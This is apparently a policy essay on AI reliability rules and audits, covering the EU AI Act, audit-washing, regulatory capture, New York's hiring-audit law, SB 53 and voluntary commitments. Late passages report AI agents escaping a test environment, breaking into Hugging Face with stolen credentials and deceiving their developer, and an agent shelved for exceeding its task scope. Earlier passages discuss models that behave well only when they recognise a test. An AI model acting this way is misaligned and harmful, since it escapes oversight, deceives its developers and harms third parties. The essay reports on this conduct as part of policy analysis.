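The European Union has made reliability a legal duty, though companies don't have to comply yet. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The system should withstand errors, faults and attacks such as data poisoning,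 in which someone tampers with the training data.

Article 15 doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate, or address whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues do consider. Its second paragraph, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* page, only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

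Technical standards are meant to supply more of the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which leaves public authorities to prove that its system breaks the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. The work fell behind, and in October 2025 they decided to let some standards skip the final vote if a consultation went well and to deal with comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

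The first standard to support the Act came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. It covers quality management, which concerns a company's procedures more than how often its product fails. The draft on cybersecurity went out for comment in May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page. Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. In 2025 the two were to share one standard, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. DIN began a separate project for each on 4 August 2026.

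Even the finished accuracy standard may not set a minimum level. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes its content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", and a single error rate is unlikely to be acceptable for both a hiring tool and a medical scanner. The standard will more likely set out how to measure accuracy and leave companies to defend the level they choose. If so, a regulator that finds a hiring tool is wrong one time in ten will still have to argue about whether that is appropriate.

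Companies also have more time than legislators first planned. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 15 does little about catastrophic risk because it applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. Article 55, which covers the most capable of these models, requires developers to evaluate them and keep them secure but sets no level of accuracy or robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both articles.

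### When working well is the problem

A system can also be reliable at something harmful. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Some systems already do more damage the better they work, such as software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or face recognition that a government uses to identify protesters. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. Making the systems more reliable wouldn't prevent these harms.

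Supporters of reliability can reply that it is defined by what people require of a system, so a regulator can write "does not discriminate" or "does not evade its monitor" into the requirement. This is a fair answer for discrimination, which an auditor can measure, but a weaker one for a model with hidden aims, which might behave well only because it recognises the test. The same problem weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous systems will fail at unimportant work first.

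People also tend to use an agent more as it becomes more reliable. If its failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was and people use it a hundred times as much, it fails ten times as often in total. People may also stop checking its work. Suppose an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of its errors, so errors reach customers in 1% of cases. The company improves the agent until it gets only 2% wrong, and then dismisses the reviewer. Twice as many errors now reach customers, even though the agent makes a fifth as many.

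Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Under their rule, the company in the example could not have dismissed the reviewer at a 2% error rate if the limit for unsupervised work had been 1%. They also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early.

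Some people object that a separate reliability requirement is unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In the meantime, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them.

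Reliability is itself a capability, which is a problem for people who fear catastrophe. An attack that takes 200 independent steps succeeds about 13% of the time if the attacker's agent gets each step right 99% of the time. An honest customer who needs 99% success on a 20-step task needs an agent that gets each step right 99.95% of the time. With that agent, the attack would succeed about 90% of the time. A law that pushed developers to make agents better at long tasks would therefore also help attackers.

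Defenders would also gain from more reliable AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, partly because it would be dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Companies will probably make agents better at long tasks whatever the law requires, because customers pay for that. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as a tenant whom a landlord's screening software confuses with a criminal. A reliability law would therefore add more if it focused on warnings when a system is likely to be wrong and on limits to the damage it can do. These measures are also less useful to attackers.

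## The case against relying on these measures

Some critics doubt that anyone should rely on AI audits. Some of them think audits protect companies from stricter rules. Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI think audits record a danger without stopping it, and opponents of regulation think audits cost so much that only the largest companies can afford them.

### Audits as a shield

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes powerful interests using it to create a false impression of accountability. One of the best-documented cases comes from American crime laboratories.

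Investigators often recover DNA from several people mixed together. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well the mixture fits one explanation, such as the suspect and two strangers, compared with another, such as three strangers. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in over 690,000 cases. American laboratories must test such a program before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should include.

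*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) treats these tests as audits and examines five reports from four laboratories. All five could pass as compliant with ASB 018 while missing its goals. For example, an analyst using STRmix has to enter the number of people who contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the result. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested the program with the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. New York's laboratory used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. It also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct some of the program's false results, but it didn't test this.

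The tests are mainly meant to establish which kinds of sample the program can handle, but none of the five reports set such limits. Federal courts have excluded DNA results in at least two cases because the samples fell outside a laboratory's stated limits. A defendant can't make that argument if the laboratory never stated any limits. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with ASB standards and other guidance in favour of admitting its results.

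This is possible because ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various problems, which they can do by writing a paragraph. Where the standard required appropriate samples, Jin and colleagues accepted any statement in a report that the samples were appropriate. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which could be met in the same way unless the technical standards are stricter.

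Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as they could, and an official inspector might be stricter. Only Maryland's laboratory claimed to comply, and three of the reports are older than the standard. Two members of the research team often testify as experts in cases involving this software. The study didn't show that any laboratory meant to mislead a court, but audit-washing doesn't require bad intentions, since a judge who takes compliance as a sign of quality is falsely reassured either way.

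It is harder to say how often audits fail in this way. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. It concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, and that much depends on whom the auditor serves. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped to overturn a British algorithm that graded school exams and to halt another that sorted visa applications. Luminos.Law, which audits AI for corporate clients, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders can't tell what it changed, though its clients may have fixed serious problems in private.

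### Regulatory capture

Companies can also weaken a law before anyone carries out an audit under it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways they can do this into 27 mechanisms in five categories. The right-hand column shows how they apply to audits.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples | How it could weaken an audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations | Legislators leave awkward subjects out of the audit |
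| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move between government and the industry | Officials go easy on a future employer |
| Market influence | 4 | Companies that set standards in a consortium | The standard is easy to pass |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading laws, punishing whistleblowers | Employees are afraid to talk to the auditor |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Paying for research, exaggerating what AI can do, claiming to be ethical without acting on it | Auditors learn their methods from research the companies paid for |

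They tested the list on 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of capture, with none in 11 of the Reuters stories.

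Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but these counts aren't a reliable measure of its extent. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. And the list counts ignoring the law as capture, although a company doesn't gain control of a regulator by breaking a privacy law. The researchers acknowledge that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its effect on regulation. Their list is more useful as a checklist when someone proposes an audit law.

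The most common arguments in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15 articles). Companies that argue this way are resisting rules, which is different from using them to avoid responsibility.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can help a company do both. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to put their users out of reach of copyright law. A company can similarly choose a technology to avoid an existing law. In 2021 Google urged the European Commission to favour privacy techniques that train a model without collecting the data in one place, and added that developers using them might be unable to give regulators the access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. Such techniques may protect users, but they would also stop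 auditors from examining the data.

Yew and Judge think companies can use evaluations to influence future laws. A company publishes a plan to add safeguards if its model reaches a certain ability, and presents its tests as rigorous enough to show when that happens. When legislators propose to make such plans binding, the company replies that the science of testing is too young. In 2024 Amodei wrote to California's legislators that the field's "nascency" was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary plan look more respectable, which makes it easier to delay the law.

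The argument has some force, because a test good enough to justify releasing a model should be good enough to require by law. But a developer could, without contradiction, trust its own test this year and not want a legislator to fix that test in law for the next ten years. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques are ineffective.

The companies have also changed their position since then. Amodei now wants third-party testing to be mandatory, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had for the first time supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. This would be surprising if safety work mainly served to prevent binding rules. A sceptic can answer that the companies now expect to control the audits. That may be true, but if opposing a law and supporting it both count as capture, the theory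 has to be tested some other way.

The best reply to these critics is that most of them want better audits. Jin and colleagues recommend standards that specify minimum tests and who must carry them out, and Birhane and colleagues list independent audits among the remedies for capture. Examinations backed by law can also hurt a company. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of Britain's data protection regulator fining TikTok for misusing children's data. But a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines has much more power than a consultant, so the example does little to defend audits that companies commission themselves.

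### Recording a danger without stopping it

An auditor can report that a developer's monitoring misses dangerous behaviour, and the developer can disagree, publish a summary and keep training the model. Unless a law gives somebody the power to intervene, the audit only creates a record, which people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe consider far too little.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superhuman AI for about two decades, wants an international halt to its development. PauseAI campaigns for a pause. Others would require developers to satisfy the authorities and get a licence before building the most capable models. This would reverse the burden of proof, because most audit laws let a developer continue unless someone finds a reason to stop it and has the power to do so.

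Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, told CBS News that government has to lead on controlling AI because developers "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". He was arguing against leaving safety to the companies, and did not reject audits. A more severe criticism is that audits make matters worse, because a certificate reassures customers and officials who would otherwise have held back.

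Even an honest audit that catches most flawed models could increase total harm if certification leads customers to use models more. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and an audit keeps 6 of them off the market. If customers use a certified model three times as much as they would have used an uncertified one, the remaining 4 do as much damage as 12 would have done uncertified. Total harm is then a fifth higher than it would have been without the audit.

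If an audit catches a share *d* of flawed models, harm rises when certification multiplies the use of approved models by more than 1/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 2.5 times for an audit that catches 60% of flawed models and 10 times for one that catches 90%. The threshold is lower if nobody can keep failed models off the market. This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for wrongful benefit decisions. It fits less well if a single use could cause a catastrophe, because the number of flawed models released then matters more than how many customers each one has.

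*Saving Face* (2020), a study of how to audit face recognition systems for present harms, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people can use a bad audit result to delay or stop a product, but that a good result does not by itself justify using it. It recommends using audits to expose blind spots, not to validate performance, which makes passing one a very low bar. A law could follow this advice by blocking a product's release if it fails an audit, but not accepting a passed audit as a legal defence.

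Supporters of audits can reply that licensing or a halt would need them too. A licensing authority has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough, and governments that agreed to a halt would need inspectors to look for hidden training runs. Starting with audits would build the methods and staff for either policy, and a bad enough finding might persuade a government to go further.

That reply depends on legislators coming back to the subject. They may instead pass an audit law, consider AI dealt with and move on, in which case the audits would have delayed the stricter law. Casper and colleagues (2025), cited by Yew and Judge, warn that calls to wait for better evidence can delay AI regulation, as they delayed tobacco regulation. But a legislator who voted down an audit bill in 2026 would probably have got no law at all rather than a halt, since Trump rejected even Amodei's proposal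 for a slowdown.

### Costs that keep competitors out

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some opponents of AI audits say the same about the leading developers. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacks a New York Times article by two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who called for mandatory audits by independent bodies under government oversight. It argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily absorb the cost, while a start-up with seven engineers could not.

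He also asks who would do the auditing, since most people able to evaluate the best models work for the companies that build them or for institutions those companies fund. This is close to what Birhane and colleagues call the revolving door, although their politics are very different from his. Much of the rest of his argument is about motives. Buchanan does advise Anthropic, as the newspaper disclosed, but that doesn't show that audits are a bad idea. The commentator also calls the threats to power grids and hospitals "entirely hypothetical", a claim that became harder to defend after OpenAI's cyber-testing incident that summer.

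The argument that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies is sound but limited. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs about $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue half of that revenue, compared with 0.2% for a company with $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

The company with seven engineers wouldn't have to pay for an audit under these laws. Illinois's audit duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, and the requirement OpenAI supports is for the largest companies. A company earning $490 million and deciding whether to grow would be a better example, but a fee of 0.2% of revenue seems unlikely to stop it. Staff time and delayed releases could cost much more than the auditor's fee, and at the higher assurance levels the fee alone is several million dollars a year. Small companies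 might also have to pay, even without a law, if large customers began to demand certificates from every supplier.

A law can also keep a bad test in use. Rabanser and colleagues dropped almost half of their airline tasks because of errors, including wrong answers in the key. If a law had required developers to pass that test, they would have had a reason to train their models to give the wrong answers. Legislators could name the goal and let an agency update the tests, but updating a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will run it again. ASB 018 advised laboratories to review their earlier tests, but none of the laboratories whose reports predated the standard had added an updated report to the public collection that Jin and colleagues used.

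Once the developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer can't monitor most of the people who use it or take it back from them. Anyone can also remove the model's safeguards, so an audit certificate that depended on them would soon mean little. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill.

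A developer of an open-weight model can still have it audited before publishing the weights, and the case for doing so is stronger because the developer can't recall the model later. An auditor would have to test the model without its safeguards, since some people will use it that way. Some open models might fail the audit, but that doesn't mean their developers are unable to comply. A general exemption for open models would also help some very large companies. Yew and Judge warn that "open source" is vague enough for a company to claim the exemption without offering the transparency that people expect from the term.

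The US administration has sided with opponents of regulation, at least on state laws. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at preventing states from regulating AI. Birhane and colleagues cite the order as one sign that governments are working against oversight. Illinois still enacted its audit law the following July.

### Where the critics contradict each other

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft federal bill in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Critics who disagree with each other can each be right about a different fault, so opposition from all sides does not necessarily mean the bill is balanced.

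Mandatory audits could both benefit large firms and hinder innovation if the costs fell on smaller competitors. They could also be both expensive and useless if auditors filled in long forms and nobody had to act on the results. The critics disagree more seriously about what the companies want. In the Reuters stories and forum articles, companies and their allies mostly argue against regulation, whereas the commentator in Dossier believes the leading developers are asking for it. Different companies may want different things, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions have changed since 2024.

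Their remedies also conflict. Requiring a licence to build would do more than any audit to keep new companies out, so anyone who objects to audits for that reason should object even more to licences. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify minimum tests because vague standards let weak audits pass. But the more precisely a standard describes a test, the more harm it does if the test turns out to be bad. Legislators can reduce but not eliminate this conflict by setting an expiry date for each test.

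These claims make different predictions, and some of them will be possible to check once audit laws take effect.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits shield companies | Companies win lawsuits or avoid other rules by citing audits that never tested the harm in question | Claimants and regulators win cases with evidence from audits |
| Audits record dangers without stopping them | Developers release models without fixing what auditors criticised | Developers delay, change or withdraw models after bad findings |
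| Certificates speed up dangerous uses | Use grows sharply after certification, and serious flaws turn up later in certified models | Customers treat certified and uncertified models alike, or later flaws are very rare |
| Audits keep competitors out | Companies stay just below the revenue threshold, or investors cite audit costs when they refuse to fund a new developer | New developers pass the threshold at the same rate as before |
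| Standards preserve bad tests | Auditors go on using a test after researchers have shown that it is faulty | The standards body replaces faulty tests within months |

There are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics on market entry, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The companies' lobbying may provide evidence sooner. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. A company that hoped to use audits to protect itself would press Congress to let it choose its auditor, keep the findings private and make a passed audit a defence in court. One that wanted to keep competitors out would ask for a lower revenue threshold, so that smaller companies had to pay for audits too.

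## Whether disclosure and audit findings change what companies do

After the Gender Shades audit, three companies replaced their faulty software within seven months, although no law required them to. People who think publicity works cite cases like this, and expect companies to improve without being ordered to because a bad published result would lose them customers, recruits or political goodwill. Sceptics think companies can tolerate bad publicity and change only when someone can fine them, sue them or keep a product off the market. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but the law doesn't penalise a bad result.

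### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for a job or promotion. They must have had the software independently audited within the past year and must post a summary of the audit on their website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, not the company that sells the software. The city doesn't approve auditors, but an auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the seller or have a financial interest in either.

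The auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate, the first group's ratio is 0.6. In an example from the city's rules, women have a ratio of 0.979 compared with men. Only 7 of 17 Native American women are selected, which gives them a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below the usual warning level of 0.8. But the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. One reason for this rule is that a single additional selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Here it would have raised the Native American women's ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

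Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

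Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts the software's score for 40%, an interview for 40% and the CV for 20% is not covered, but would be if it moved one percentage point from the interview to the score.

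Local Law 144 does not stop an employer with a bad ratio from continuing to use the tool. The city's guidance says the law requires no specific action after an audit, though employers must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

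An outsider can't tell whether this is the mass disobedience it looks like, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That is a change in conduct, but it didn't help applicants in other cities.

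The published results were suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, and didn't answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

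A larger study found worse results for employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies are more compatible than they look, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in that 53%, and the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. Some employers evidently do publish unwelcome figures rather than conceal them.

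The figures are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects half the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 30 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case assumption to the ratios for which the audits gave enough information, and calculated that 70% could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator instead of real applicants' scores, so its results had no clear connection with how the tool treats people.

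None of this shows whether hiring has become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Most reports didn't say which version of the tool the auditor had tested, so a better ratio in 2024 might reflect a better tool, different applicants or different data.

Applicants can't put much pressure on employers either. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. Even those who find them can only decide not to apply, because the law doesn't require employers to offer another form of assessment.

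That left enforcement to the city, which mostly waited for complaints. New York State's Comptroller examined the city's work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI is one of the main sellers of these audits.) According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city has since promised to look for violations more actively, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

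An employer with a bad audit may save money by hiding it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city caught one offender in 17 and always imposed the maximum, hiding the audit would cost about $32,000 a year on average. If publishing a ratio of 0.6 raised the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by one percentage point, publishing would cost $50,000 on average.

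The city could change this calculation by catching more offenders or raising the fines. Legislators could also stop claimants from using an employer's published audit against that employer. More employers would then probably publish their audits, but rejected applicants would lose the evidence that made the audits useful to them.

### A public score for developers

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people get and use it. A low score carries no penalty, so the index tests more directly whether publicity alone changes what developers do.

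| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that publicity can get companies to disclose information. For that edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about their own models, and the developers revealed facts they had never made public before. Scores later fell, partly because the researchers revised their indicators for 2025 and scored a different group of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the researchers also concluded that transparency had got worse.

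In the 2025 edition, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. This hinders both research communities, because someone studying discrimination needs to know about the data and the effects, and someone looking for an undisclosed training run needs to know about the computing power.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean safer conduct, because the index rewards disclosure regardless of what is disclosed. A developer can earn the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. IBM had the highest score in 2025, with 95 points. A customer can infer from this that IBM explains its models unusually well, but not how often they fail or what someone could do with them.

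### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 gives some disclosures legal force. It has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's requirements.

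| Duty | Who must do it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new model | All covered developers; large ones add the results of their risk assessments | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents | All covered developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
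| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using models internally, normally every three months | Large developers | The same office |

The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state can sue over these violations, though whistleblowers can sue if the company retaliates against them.

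Under this law, the quarterly summaries about internal models are confidential, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes, so public pressure can do little to change how companies handle those models. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, and it keeps dangerous details from attackers. But it also means only officials can respond if a summary describes a serious danger.

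The law has affected what companies publish. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the framework only partly covers internal models. A developer can publish everything the law requires and still leave out the information about internal models that people worried about loss of control most want to read. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes SB 53 for providing "disclosure of intent" where good governance would need verified compliance.

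*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. It calls the law a critical first step, mainly because the law should produce evidence for later policy, which is an easier test to pass than making developers behave more safely.

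Singer and colleagues also treat some basic matters as choices California still has to make, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Until the state decides how much detail to require, it will be hard to say whether a thin framework breaks the law. They add that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. Critics of regulatory capture complain about this sort of move, though it doesn't discredit the study.

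The best-known loss of control over AI in 2026 may have fallen outside SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in might still qualify because the agents deceived their developer, but that is open to dispute.

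### Promises without penalties

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown. The average score was just over half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights.

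A company that scored zero here may have protected its models well but published nothing about it, possibly for fear of helping thieves. This is another case of null compliance. The scores do show that after two years of public attention, most of these companies still gave outsiders no way to check that promise.

A company can also change its promise. Anthropic's scaling policy had committed it to pause development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on disclosure, through published roadmaps and risk reports. A law like SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this change, because it requires large developers to report major changes to their frameworks within 30 days but doesn't require them to get approval.

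In September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
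3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of findings and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The last layer sensibly addresses the complaint that audits only record dangers, because it makes someone responsible for fixing them. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, who counts as independent, or whether the public may read the audit. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for breaking the agreement, though it says it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

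About seven weeks after the accord, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators and said they supported commitments including the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI says the evaluators will get access to source code, training data and staff where their work requires it.

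No law compelled OpenAI to give this access, but the accord may not be the only reason it did. Altman had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, Congress was considering a bill to require them, and California sued OpenAI the same week. The companies may keep a voluntary promise while legislators are watching and drop it afterwards. The announcement also covers what OpenAI must do if evaluators find something wrong in much less detail than what they can see.

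### What can follow a bad finding

Four kinds of consequence are available, and they suit different harms.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What it does well | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory fix | A regulator or a court | Removes the fault for everyone the system affects | Someone has to specify the repair and check it |
| Fine | A regulator, or a court at the state's request | Makes a violation cost something even if nobody can prove harm | A rich company may prefer to pay |
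| Liability | People who were harmed, or the state | Can compensate victims | Usually comes after the harm, and gives companies a reason to hide evidence |
| Halted release | The developer, or an authority with the legal power | Prevents the product from harming customers | The developer may go on using the model internally |

For a hiring tool, a mandatory fix and compensation would give rejected applicants most of what they could want. Local Law 144 provides neither and leaves both to discrimination law. Broadband Breakfast's list of questions for the next Congress includes whether a Democratic House would pair audits with mandatory fixes.

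A fine changes a company's behavior only if it is large enough to matter to the company. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Fines under the EU's AI Act can rise with a company's worldwide turnover, which avoids this problem.

People who fear a catastrophe care most about the power to halt a model. OpenAI used that power in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI agent, because the agent didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in the company's own tests. This is evidence that companies sometimes act on bad results without a penalty, even when that means an expensive delay to a flagship product.

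This case is little evidence about outside audits, because OpenAI's own staff made the finding. OpenAI also chose what result would be bad enough to stop the release, and it made the decision two months after a public scandal about agents that exceeded their limits. The decision might have been different in a calmer year or at a more reckless company. Outsiders don't know how many worrying results have failed to stop a release. The decision concerned a public release, so it doesn't by itself protect anyone from what the agent might do on OpenAI's own computers.

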